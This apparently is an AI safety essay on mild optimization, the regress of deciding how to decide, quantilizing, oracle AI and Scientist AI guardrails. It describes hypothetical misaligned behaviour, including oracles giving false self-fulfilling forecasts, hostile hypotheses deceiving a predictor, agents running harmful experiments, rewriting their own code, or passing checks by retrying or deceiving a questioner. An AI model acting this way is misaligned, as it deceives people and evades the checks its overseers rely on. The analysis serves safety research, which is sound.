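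All these methods deal with one question at a time. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, tested whether models can choose which questions are worth working on. They gave seven models mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions, with a point value for each question and a single token budget for the whole exam. The models could answer the questions in any order and skip any of them.

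The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given. On exams with 20 questions, later questions tended to get fewer tokens (the correlation between position and tokens was −0.48). The correlation between point value and tokens was only 0.11. DeepSeek-V4 Flash did substantial work on fewer than five of the 20 questions. When asked to plan their budget, the models spread their effort more evenly but did not direct it to the more valuable questions. Harder questions did get more tokens, but this effect weakened as the exams grew longer. Fan and colleagues take this to mean that a model simply keeps working on a hard question once it has started.

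So these seven models, all from DeepSeek or Qwen, contain nothing like a metareasoner that maximizes over questions. The strongest systems from other developers may do better. Training may also supply the missing ability, since Fan and colleagues cite a method that teaches models to solve or skip questions under a shared token limit. But this weakness does not make the models mild. They ignored the point values, so telling a model that a task is worth little effort may not make it stop early, and designers who want it to stop will probably have to enforce the limit.

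## The regress of deciding how to decide

An agent that decides what to think about by the value of each computation has to estimate that value, and estimating is also a computation. If estimating takes effort, the agent has reason to ask whether the estimate is worth making, and answering that question takes effort too. In daily life, people stop asking these higher-order questions at some point. In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, Lin asks what would make it rational to stop there.

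The higher questions can be worth asking. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) describes an agent that can take either $100 or a second prize, which is worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. If the agent thinks both equally likely, each prize looks worth $100, and testing the number would raise its expected winnings by $50, to $150. But the agent doesn't know whether the test costs $20 or $90, and at an average cost of $55 the test isn't worth running. If the agent can find out the cost for $2, however, it will run the test only if it costs $20, and gain $13 on average. This agent therefore benefits from thinking about how to think, but it also had to think to work out that the cost was worth asking about.

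### Cost, procedure and justification

One worry about the regress of deciding how to decide is that thinking about thinking will use up all the agent's time. Suppose an agent may spend 10 seconds choosing an action, 5 seconds choosing how to spend those 10, 2.5 seconds choosing how to spend those 5, and so on. The total never exceeds 20 seconds, however many levels there are. In *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, the philosopher and economist Mongin (2000) uses converging series like this one to answer the objection that nobody can get through infinitely many stages of reasoning.

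The schedule limits how long each level may think, but it doesn't determine what any level should choose. The level with 5 seconds could compare questions carefully or pick one at random, and finish on time either way.

An agent also could not carry out the whole schedule. Each level has to finish before the level below can start, so the agent would have to begin at the highest level, but there is no highest level. On a computer that needs a nanosecond for each operation, the 35th level would not have time for even one. This is the regress of procedure. Something other than the agent's choice must determine what happens at the top, and in a computer the program determines it. This regress therefore ends in any real machine, though possibly in a rule that nobody could justify.

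The regress of justification concerns whether that rule is any good. A program that always thinks for 10 seconds does stop, but this doesn't show that 10 seconds was a sensible choice. A rule can also be sensible even if the agent following it never worked out why. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) reviews two common responses. One weakens the standards of rationality, and the other counts behaviour as rational if the deliberation behind it was. The paper defends a third, called level separation, which assesses an action separately from the deliberation that produced it. This fits a machine with a fixed program quite well, because its designers can have good reasons for choosing the program even if the machine never computes them.

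### Whether higher levels change the answer

In *Why Bounded Rationality?*, a 1996 survey of economic models, Conlisk writes the regress as the series of problems *P*, *F*(*P*), *F*²(*P*) and so on, where *P* is the original decision and *F* adds the cost of solving the problem it is applied to. He found only three papers that discussed the regress in any detail: Lipman's, a 1988 paper by Philippe Mongin and Bernard Walliser, and the philosopher Holly Smith's *Deciding How to Decide: Is There a Regress Problem?* (1991).

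Conlisk suggests that, in practice, economists should consider only *P*, the original problem, and *F*(*P*), the problem of how much to think about *P*. His agent starts with a rule of thumb that takes no effort and can move towards the perfect decision by thinking more. If thinking takes a great deal of effort, the agent keeps the rule of thumb, and if thinking takes none, it reaches the perfect decision. But Conlisk sees a difficulty with assuming that the agent chooses the best amount of thinking. If it can't solve *P*, there is no clear reason to expect it to solve *F*(*P*), which is often harder.

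He answers that an agent might learn the right amount of effort through experience. He considers the conditions for this to be delicate, because the best amount must be the same for every problem in the series and the agent must settle on it. An agent that paints similar cars every day might learn how long to plan. An agent facing a new kind of task has no such experience, so economists who assume that it thinks for the best length of time do so only for convenience.

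Another defense of stopping early is that little may be at stake. In the example with the two prizes, an agent that never tests the number expects $100, and one that learned the cost of the test for free would expect $115. So thinking about whether to ask the cost can't be worth more than $15. If the stakes shrink quickly from level to level, a crude rule near the top will lose very little. But the agent needs some estimate of the stakes, and at the top level it must already have one.

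Mongin argues that a regress is harmless if the answer stops changing beyond some level, and he tries to show that optimization often fails this test. His model, adapted from the one he published with Walliser, concerns a firm that decides how many workers to hire based on the wage. Suppose the firm does best with ten workers when the wage is low and five when it is high. It pays programmers to calculate its hiring rule, and a rule with more distinct decisions costs more.

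The rule "ten if the wage is low, five if it is high" contains two decisions. When the wage is low, "always hire ten" earns the same profit and costs less, because it contains only one decision. The same is true of "always hire five" when the wage is high. The second level therefore replaces the original rule with a choice between these two simpler ones. But this choice depends on the wage, so it also contains two decisions, and the third level replaces it for the same reason, and so on. Mongin proves that, under this assumption about costs, the series of rules never settles unless the best original rule was to hire the same number at every wage.

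The proof is less damaging than it sounds, because the rules can keep changing while the hiring stays the same. If "always hire ten" and "always hire five" cost the same, the firm hires ten workers at the low wage and five at the high one on every level. With other costs, Mongin shows only that the hiring could change too. He also accepts that the result depends on the assumptions, and calls it an argument, not an impossibility theorem.

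Mongin's reply to a further objection matters more for mildness. The objection is that if every way of deciding leads to a regress, the regress is no reason to prefer one to another. Mongin answers that some routines trivially settle on a rule. For example, an agent could optimize up to a certain level and always keep its existing rule above that, though this may be grossly inefficient. So a designer who ends the regress with a fixed routine isn't spoiling an otherwise perfectly coherent agent, because an agent that maximizes at every level may never settle on a rule.

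### Lipman's fixed point

Lipman himself defends optimization. He starts with the available actions, which in his example are the two prizes, and adds every procedure for learning more about them, such as testing the number. The agent is also uncertain about these procedures, so he adds every procedure for learning about those, such as asking what the test costs. He asks whether this process ever produces a complete set of options, one that already contains every way of reducing the agent's uncertainty about the options in it. Such a set is a fixed point, because adding another level leaves it unchanged. Trammell (2021), in *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty*, looks for fixed points in a parallel regress, in which someone who is unsure which decision theory is right is also unsure how to choose between them.

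Collecting the options from levels 1, 2, 3 and so on isn't always enough. A procedure might examine something new from the first level, then something new from the second, and continue forever. It draws on all the levels, so it doesn't belong to any one of them. Lipman gives three conditions that together exclude such cases:

- every computation has a finite number of possible results;
- every procedure has a limit on its number of steps;
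- no computation draws on infinitely many levels at once.

A computer with a finite memory and a deadline would plausibly meet all three.

Without these conditions, Lipman continues the levels past infinity, numbering them with ordinals, which extend the counting numbers. One level comes after all the finite ones, another after that, and so on. He proves that the set of options is complete at a level α, where α is a limit (a level with no level immediately before it), if

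cf(α) > max(ξ, |*H*|) for every procedure

Here cf(α), the cofinality of α, is the length of the shortest rising sequence of lower levels that approaches α. The number ξ limits how many levels one computation can draw on, and |*H*| is the number of different histories of computation that a procedure can generate. If the inequality holds, no procedure can draw on enough levels to reach α, so every procedure already appears at some lower level. Lipman shows that a high enough α always exists. For example, if every computation returns 0 or 1 and draws on finitely many levels, the first uncountable ordinal is high enough.

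The agent takes the option that looks best to it from the complete set. The levels are part of the economist's construction, and the agent doesn't reason through them. This answers the regress of justification in a limited sense, since it shows that one can consistently describe an agent as both limited and optimizing. But the proof doesn't show how to construct the set or what the agent should do first, and it takes the agent's first impressions as given, however wrong they are. Lipman also notes that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself.

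Lipman thinks the agent must choose what looks best, because he sees no other way to explain its behaviour. His theorems don't depend on this, because they concern which procedures the set contains. A satisficer or a quantilizer could choose from the same set. This wouldn't make the agent mild throughout, because the set also includes an exhaustive search for the highest-scoring action, and a satisficer may accept that search if it is adequate.

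### Moving the optimization to the designer

Russell and Subramanian take the optimization out of the agent altogether. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program is the best one for its machine and its environment. If *M* is the machine, *E* the environment and *U* the utility function, the program is

argmax over *l* of E[*U* | *M* runs *l* in *E*]

where *l* ranges over all the programs that *M* can run. The definition makes no demands on the steps of the agent's reasoning. Russell and Subramanian show how to construct such agents for a simple class of machines in a broad class of environments with time limits, and illustrate this with a model of automated mail sorting.

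Suppose a sorting machine has one second for each letter. A slow reading program takes 0.9 seconds and is right 99 per cent of the time, and a quick one takes 0.2 seconds and is right 90 per cent of the time. A third program spends 0.2 seconds deciding which of the two to use. If it chooses the slow one, it finishes after 1.1 seconds, which is too late. The best of the three is the slow program, which does no metareasoning. The designer can work this out once, before the machine starts, so the machine spends no time on the choice.

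People and institutions do something similar when they adopt a rule, delegate a decision, or pick an option without weighing the alternatives. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1999), in *Second-Order Decisions*, point out that some of these strategies take a lot of effort beforehand and little at the moment of decision. A bounded-optimal program is an extreme case of this kind of strategy.

The agent no longer faces the regresses of cost and procedure, but the designer now faces both. Das, a computer scientist who favours bounded optimality, notes that it depends on the set of problems the designer expects, and that it is not obvious how to choose this set. If the post office later allows only half a second for each letter, the slow reader will miss every deadline. Das adds that finding the best program is intractable, so designers typically can't build an agent that is provably bounded-optimal.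 In practice, their regress also ends in a procedure that nobody has shown to be the best. They use a method that has worked before, such as gradient descent, and stop when time or money runs out.

### Where mildness can enter

Designers could make only the bottom level mild, so that the agent chooses its action by a mild rule and every level above maximizes. A random final choice may then achieve little, as in the case of the metareasoner that wrote 15 variants of its preferred plan. Adding another maximizing level wouldn't help, since it would search for more efficient ways to get the same result.

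They could instead make every level mild. Suppose each level makes one choice by quantilizing. With the same *q* throughout, the density ratios would multiply from level to level, as they do across a series of decisions. But designers can reduce the selection from level to level in the same way as the time. Halving the selection in nats means replacing *q* with its square root:

| Level | Time allowed (seconds) | Total time so far (seconds) | *q* | Largest density ratio so far |
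|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (chooses the action) | 10 | 10 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 0.32 | 32 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 0.56 | 56 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 18.75 | 0.75 | 75 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 19.375 | 0.87 | 87 |
| Limit, however many levels | – | 20 | – | 100 |

The total selection never exceeds that of a single quantilizer with *q* = 0.01. But the higher levels apply very little selection, with the fifth discarding only the worst 13 per cent of its options. Each level also needs its own trusted base distribution, just as each step of a quantilizing planner does.

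No level in the table maximizes, but this can change if a higher level sets the limits for a lower one. For example, a higher level might set a satisficer's threshold to maximize the average result minus a penalty for thinking. The lower level would still satisfice, but faster hardware would raise its threshold, as it did for the maximizing hill climber.

The fixed procedure that ends the regress can also be mild. For example, an agent might go through ten questions in a set order, spend a second on each, and take the first adequate plan it finds. No part of this agent maximizes anything while it runs, but training may have optimized the order of the questions. Ten questions have 3,628,800 possible orders, and if training tried them all and kept the one with the highest score, it applied 21.8 bits of selection before the agent started. This is true whether or not training also produces a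 search inside the agent.

Training is less flexible than a maximizing metareasoner, because it has to select one order of questions for all tasks, while a metareasoner can select a new order for each. But training will still exploit an error that recurs in every task. For example, if the score never includes the harm from paint fumes, training will tend to put a question about fumes last, and the agent will usually find an adequate plan before it reaches that question.

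To avoid maximizing at any level, designers would have to choose the procedure by some standard other than the score, or choose mildly among the adequate ones. For example, they could take the first order that seems sensible and passes a set of safety tests, though they would probably give up some performance. If they compared a thousand such orders and kept the highest-scoring one, they would bring back about 10 bits of selection.

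Megan Kinniment suggests constraining the agent's own thinking through its utility function, which could cover every level of the hierarchy at once. Thinking is a physical process, so each level takes time and electricity on some machine. A limit of 20 seconds of processor time therefore applies to all the levels together, and nobody has to count them or divide the time between them. This stops the agent from using ever more resources to decide how to decide, but it doesn't make the agent's choices mild, because 20 seconds may be plenty for an efficient search such as hill climbing.

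A fixed procedure also has to stay fixed to prevent the regress. If the agent can rewrite its own code, its top-level procedure becomes one more option to evaluate, and the regress starts again. An agent that only works through its ten questions won't consider a rewrite unless one of them leads it to, but an agent with a maximizing level above the list will replace the list as soon as it expects the gain in score from another list to exceed the loss from switching.

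## Strong inquiry combined with mild decisions

Most remedies for hard inner search limit all of an agent's thinking, so they also limit what it can find out. A more selective proposal lets the agent pursue accurate beliefs as hard as it can and requires mildness only when it acts on them. The painting agent could learn everything about paint, weather and car thieves and would still stop after one adequate coat.

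### Why accuracy seems safe to maximize

The best argument for this proposal is that accuracy is not a proxy for what people value. A rain forecast is meant to match the weather, and anyone can check whether it does. A count of pink cars, by contrast, only approximates what the owner wants, and the approximation fails when the count is pushed to an extreme.

An accuracy score also has its peak in the right place. Suppose the true probability of rain is *p*, the forecaster reports *r*, and the penalty is the squared difference between *r* and the outcome, which counts as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The expected penalty is

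*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²

The expected penalty is smallest when the reported probability *r* equals the true probability *p*. If the true probability is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.21 and reporting 1 gives 0.30. Harder optimization moves the report closer to 0.7, and once the report reaches 0.7, further optimization can't reduce the expected penalty.

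Better beliefs also weaken the optimizer's curse. In the earlier example with 1,000 equally good plans, an agent that knew they were equal would attribute any difference in their estimates to noise and overrate none of them. But inquiry can't correct the score. If the score leaves out the harm from paint fumes, even perfect knowledge of that harm won't affect the agent's choice.

The argument also works only for a network that training has selected for how well it predicts a fixed set of data. An agent with accuracy as its *goal* selects among actions, and it might seize other people's computers to improve its forecasts. The most developed version of the proposal, Scientist AI, therefore relies on a predictor that is supposed to have no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe Scientist AI as a system that explains events and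 estimates their probability, and they argue that understanding is intrinsically safer than acting.

### When the best plan is a question of fact

The true answer to "Which plan would paint the most cars?" is a maximizing plan. A predictor with no goal of painting cars could give that answer honestly, but anyone who carried out the plan would still do what a maximizer would have done. Picking the best of a trillion possible plans takes about 40 bits of selection, whether the designers call the result a belief or a decision.

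Such questions are hard to ban outright. An agent could number all the plans and ask whether the best one is in the first half of the list, then ask the same about half of the remaining plans, and so on. Forty yes-or-no answers would identify the best plan, even though every answer would be true and none would describe a plan.

It is safer to ask what would happen if the agent carried out a particular plan, provided the plan comes from a trusted source. Suppose the agent draws 20 plans from what careful people would do and asks the predictor about each. Even if it picks the best of the 20, it can't make any plan more than 20 times as likely as it would be in a single draw, however powerful the predictor is. Strong inquiry clearly helps here, because a better predictor lets the agent choose better among the same 20 plans. This limit no longer applies if the agent asks about a million plans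 that its own search has refined.

### Experiments and questions as actions

Someone has to collect the data a predictor needs. To learn whether paint fumes are harmful, an agent could consult a chemistry handbook, or it could spray a street with paint and count the people who go to hospital. If the handbook would remove 80 per cent of its uncertainty and the spraying would remove all of it, an agent that maximizes information will spray the street. Its belief about the fumes will be accurate, but it will have chosen its action using a score that leaves out the harm.

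Bengio and colleagues (2025) suggest deriving experiments from a Scientist AI's predictions, which would avoid the need for an agent trained by reinforcement learning. One Scientist AI would propose the experiments, and a more powerful one would assess their safety. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects that if a Scientist AI is trustworthy, it is unclear why anyone needs a second one as a filter.

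The objection is incomplete because the two systems would answer different questions. An honest answer to "Which experiment would teach us the most?" may well be to spray the street. Even if that answer is honest, someone still has to ask whether the experiment would hurt anyone. But one trustworthy system could answer both questions, so the objection does weaken the case for two separate machines.

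Even an agent that only thinks can go wrong if a flawed objective determines which questions it asks, because it may never ask about side effects such as fumes. Scoring its answers for accuracy can't correct this, since the score covers only the questions it asked.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A shop forecasts that it will sell 100 loaves, so it orders 100. Two hundred customers each want a loaf, but the shop can sell only 100, so its records show a perfect forecast. Checking the forecast against actual sales fails to reveal the error because the forecast influenced sales by limiting the order.

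Abram Demski's 2019 story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" is about a forecasting system that people set up to be accurate but ends up interfering with the world. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes the incentive behind this. If designers judge an oracle, a system that only answers questions, by the accuracy of its predictions, it can score better by making the world more predictable. For example, a highly trusted oracle could forecast that share prices will rise, and investors who believed it would push prices up.

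An example from Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, makes it possible to calculate this incentive. A founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how much money arrives and how hard everyone works. Heitzig gives a formula for the reaction, from which one can work out the squared-error penalty for each answer:

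| Announced chance of success | Actual chance after the announcement | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Three of the answers, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, become accurate once the oracle announces them. But an oracle that minimizes its penalty will instead announce certain failure or certain success, both of which are false, because extreme announcements make the outcome easier to predict. So when predictions influence events, maximizing a score for accuracy can produce inaccurate answers.

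A predictor may not need a detailed model of itself for this to happen. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* suggests that a rough outside view of itself and a belief in "superpredictors" could be enough. If the predictor has learned that such systems' forecasts tend to come true, it may take the existence of a forecast as evidence for the event.

Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle has no incentive to influence people through its answers. On a small, random share of occasions, a machine hides the oracle's answer from everyone and later scores it against what happened. The oracle gets no reward for answers that people read, so its best policy is to predict what would happen if nobody saw the answer.

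This protection can fail when several developers run counterfactual oracles. Hiding one oracle's answer doesn't hide the others', and oracles that learn from each other's effects could still end up making manipulative predictions. Heitzig also objects that the answer describes a world in which nobody reads it. In the startup example, the chance of success is 0.4 if the oracle gives no answer, but it drops to 0.31 once the founder and her investors read "0.4".

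Heitzig accepts that answers will influence people, since that is why people ask, and tries to take away the oracle's choice among self-fulfilling answers. The oracle would have to report a set of probabilities instead of a single number. This would be the smallest set that contains exactly the probabilities that could result from readers acting on the set or on any part of it. Heitzig proves that such a set always exists. If the answer can't affect the outcome, the set contains just the ordinary probability.

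If the oracle must answer with an interval, and readers react to a range no more extremely than they would to some number within it, the founder would hear "0.1 to 0.4". This range runs from the chance of success without an answer to the value that repeated asking would settle on. It leaves out 0.9, which is also self-fulfilling. A variant that includes every such value gives "0.1 to 0.9", which is fairer but much less informative. Either rule prevents the oracle from choosing an outcome it prefers, but the designers' choice of rule may still affect whether the startup succeeds.

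### Hypotheses that contain agents

An accurate predictor of a world containing agents has to model what those agents will do. *Embedded Agency* warns more generally that an optimizing agent might create other optimizers as subroutines, intentionally or not. One of a predictor's hypotheses could be such an optimizer.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has described how this might happen in Solomonoff induction, which favours short programs. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of them. If these beings realized that someone was using programs like theirs to make predictions, they could make their universe output correct predictions until an important one came up, and then output whatever served their aims. As with the switching programs in the theorem by Cohen and colleagues, no amount of earlier data would distinguish this hypothesis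 from one that keeps predicting correctly.

The damage depends on the weight of the hostile hypothesis. Suppose an honest hypothesis gives a plan a 0.5 chance of causing a disaster, and a hypothesis controlled by hostile beings gives it zero. If the hostile hypothesis has a weight of one in a million, the predictor will report almost exactly 0.5. If it has a weight of 0.99, the predictor will report 0.005, and the plan will pass a safety check that allows a risk of 1 per cent.

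A universe with scheming inhabitants is a roundabout explanation of any data, but Christiano doubts that its weight would be tiny, because an honest program must also specify where in its universe the data comes from, which may take many bits. The beings could save some of those bits by concentrating on places where predictions matter. If this saved 30 bits and the rest of their program needed 10 extra, their hypothesis would have about a million times the weight of the honest one. Nobody knows the real numbers, and a trained network doesn't run through all programs. But the argument shows that seeking the best explanation of the data, with no goal at all, is not automatically safe.

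One of Yudkowsky's principles for corrigibility is that the system should not model other minds at all. Max Harms calls this an extreme overreaction. He agrees that an AI shouldn't run detailed models of hostile minds, but he doubts that it could work with people without modelling them. To accept correction, for example, it has to tell an operator who wants to shut it down from one who is only discussing how it should respond to a shutdown command.

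### Separate questioners and epistemic whitelisting

Two other principles on Yudkowsky's list place the boundary inside the system. Under "separate superior questioners", one component looks for a solution within a narrow horizon, such as a single day, and another checks whether that solution would have large effects over the next year. The questioner may think somewhat harder than the solution-finder, but it only answers yes or no. Its answers set off simple warnings and don't influence which solutions the system produces.

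This last restriction greatly reduces the risk of acting on a dangerous plan. Suppose 99 per cent of the solution-finder's plans are dangerous, and the questioner passes every safe plan but misses 5 per cent of the dangerous ones. If the system stops at a warning and calls its operators, it will act on a dangerous plan about 5 per cent of the time. If it instead keeps generating plans until one passes, it will do so about 83 per cent of the time, because it is now searching for any plan that passes the check, and most of those are dangerous plans the questioner missed.

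When most plans are safe, retrying does much less harm. If 1 per cent of the plans are dangerous, the same questioner reduces that to about 0.05 per cent of the plans that pass. So designers could allow retries when they trust the source of the plans, but they should treat a long run of warnings as a reason to stop.

Harms sees some value in dividing the work, because bad reasoning in one part is less likely to spread to the others. He objects that separate components can miss a danger they would have seen together. In an example he admits is cartoonish, one component designs cars and another assesses their long-term effects. The design includes an AI in every car, and the cars will later conspire. The designer doesn't think about long-term effects, and the assessor can't see the designer's reasoning, so neither warns of the danger.

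Designers could solve much of this by making the barrier one-way. The questioner could read the full design and all the reasoning behind it, while the solution-finder received nothing from the questioner. The barrier is meant to stop strong reasoning from guiding the search for a plan, and letting the questioner read more doesn't cause that. The questioner would still have to understand what it read, though, and a sufficiently clever design might deceive it.

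"Epistemic whitelisting" is close to the opposite of unlimited inquiry. The system should work out only what it needs to know for its task and should keep different subjects apart where possible. It shouldn't reason about its operators while designing a tool for moving molecules, for instance, since Yudkowsky thinks many threats come from reasoning across subjects. A painting agent that knew only about paint and cars would never think of manipulating the owner, but it might not find out that the fumes harm the neighbours either. Whitelisting therefore suits tasks whose side effects people already understand. For other tasks, it needs a separate questioner with wider knowledge.

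### Scientist AI

Scientist AI separates a predictor from the code around it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train the predictor and why it should be safe.

The training data separates facts from claims. When a flat-earth society says that the Earth is accelerating upwards, the data records only that the society said so. Whether the claim is true is a separate, hidden variable, and the predictor estimates its probability from all the evidence. A language model trained to continue text may copy the goals and deceptions in it, whereas this predictor should treat them as things to explain. The paper specifies what converting ordinary text into such records must achieve, but doesn't provide a finished algorithm.

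The other main requirement is "consequence-invariant" training. Developers train the predictor on a fixed dataset and never reward it, or choose between versions of it, based on what happened after people used its predictions. They may include those events in the data for a later training run. The rule removes the direct incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions, but a company could easily break it by accident. If it trained 1,000 predictors and kept the one whose users were happiest, it would have applied about 10 bits of selection for pleasing people.

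At deployment, a guardrail compares the risk of answering with the risk of not answering, and withholds the answer if it would raise the log odds of harm by more than a threshold. Suppose the chance of harm is 0.001 if the system doesn't answer and 0.003 if it does. Answering roughly triples the odds, which raises the log odds by 1.1 nats, so a threshold of 0.7 would block the answer. The same threshold would allow an answer that raises the chance of harm from 0.2 to 0.33, because that only about doubles the odds.

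The safety argument compares predictors that fit the training target about equally well. Among these, let *R* be the largest share that would be dangerous if training had not favoured any of them, and let *C* limit how many times more common training can make the dangerous ones. Then

probability of getting a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times as common, the probability of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million. This bound has the same form as the one for a quantilizer fed by a planner, with *C* in place of the planner's density ratio *K*. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because a serious catastrophe would require many coordinated errors, and that *C* is small because training never rewards the consequences of predictions. Both claims are plausible, but the multiplication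 can't establish either.

The bound also covers only some dangers. It measures harm by the ideal Bayesian prediction from the available data, so it assumes that this prediction accounts for the relevant hazards. If hostile hypotheses dominated the ideal prediction, a predictor that matched it perfectly would have the same problem. According to the paper, harmful mechanisms should make up a small part of a neutral prior, but Christiano disputes this. The bound also doesn't cover misuse or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor, so it offers no protection if someone writes code that requests the plan that would paint the most cars.

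*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* raises a further difficulty for the plan to use Scientist AI as a guardrail on other systems. It proves theorems about filters that screen prompts to a more powerful model, and concludes that a Scientist AI in this role could not reliably block every harmful prompt. It also argues that if the Scientist AI were as capable as the model it guards, people could use it directly instead. That doesn't seem to follow, because a predictor and an agent of equal ability do different jobs, and many people will want the agent.

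*AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger set of controls. For example, an agent might propose installing a software patch. The predictor would forecast the consequences, and a separate layer would compare the forecast with fixed safety limits before allowing the installation. Other checks, at least partly independent of the predictor, would run alongside it. These checks would help against errors that only the predictor makes, but less against hazards that don't show up in the evidence they share with it.

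### Aspiration-based agents

Heitzig has also worked on mild decisions. His project SatisfIA, which began in 2023, develops agents that try to meet an aspiration, such as a target for the expected score, without exceeding it. Such an agent has to know whether it can reach its target, which might seem to require first working out the best reachable score. That would be the most dangerous kind of strong inquiry, since finding the best score usually means finding the plan that achieves it.

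The agent has to know or estimate the best possible result if its designers set the target as a share of that result, such as 40 per cent, but not if they set a fixed number. Suppose the agent should paint 40 cars on average. If it knows one ordinary plan that paints 30 and another that paints 50, it can meet the target by tossing a coin to choose between them, without working out the most cars it could paint.

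Knowing the best plan can also make the decision worse. Suppose an agent is meant to paint 40 cars on average, and it has found one plan that paints a million cars and another that paints none. It can meet the target exactly by choosing the extreme plan once in 25,000 times and doing nothing otherwise, though each decision then carries a small chance of disaster. Designers could rule this out by requiring every possible result, not just the average, to be near 40. But an agent that had only considered ordinary plans wouldn't have had this option.

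### When the separation holds

An agent can combine strong inquiry with mild decisions if its designers restrict what it may ask, how much the answers may influence it, and who chooses the questions.

The safest questions are about the consequences of plans from a trusted source. Questions about the best plan, the most persuasive message or the most informative experiment require the predictor to optimize, and a truthful answer contains the result of that optimization. When the answer could affect the outcome, the designers must also specify whether the predictor should assume that someone reads the answer.

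The influence of an answer depends on how many different answers are possible. Suppose the predictor can send one of 2^*k* messages, and the designers know how the agent would react to each. Harm is never negative, so the harm that follows any single message can't exceed the total over all the messages. Therefore

expected harm after the predictor's message ≤ 2^*k* × average expected harm after a random message

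For example, a predictor might choose among eight ordinary ways to paint a car, which takes three bits. If a random choice among the eight would cause serious harm one time in 1,000, even a hostile predictor can't raise the risk above 8 in 1,000. The designers don't have to trust its beliefs, training or internal hypotheses for this limit to hold. With 40 yes-or-no answers, the limit is about a trillion times the original risk, which makes it useless. A page of written explanation can carry thousands of bits. Scientist AI is supposed to supply explanations so that people can check its reasoning, but those explanations also give it far more room to influence them.

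The bound assumes that the predictor affects the agent only through these messages, and that random messages would do little harm. A mild agent that chooses among ordinary plans meets the second assumption, but an agent that treats each message as a line of code and runs the result probably doesn't.

Finally, the flawed objective must not determine which questions the agent asks. People could write a fixed list of questions about the task and its side effects, and the agent could ask all of them before acting. For an unfamiliar task the list will be incomplete, so the agent may need to add its own questions. This is fairly safe if the agent can answer them just by thinking. If answering them takes an experiment, the experiment should pass the same mild decision rule as any other action, even if its only purpose is to gain information.
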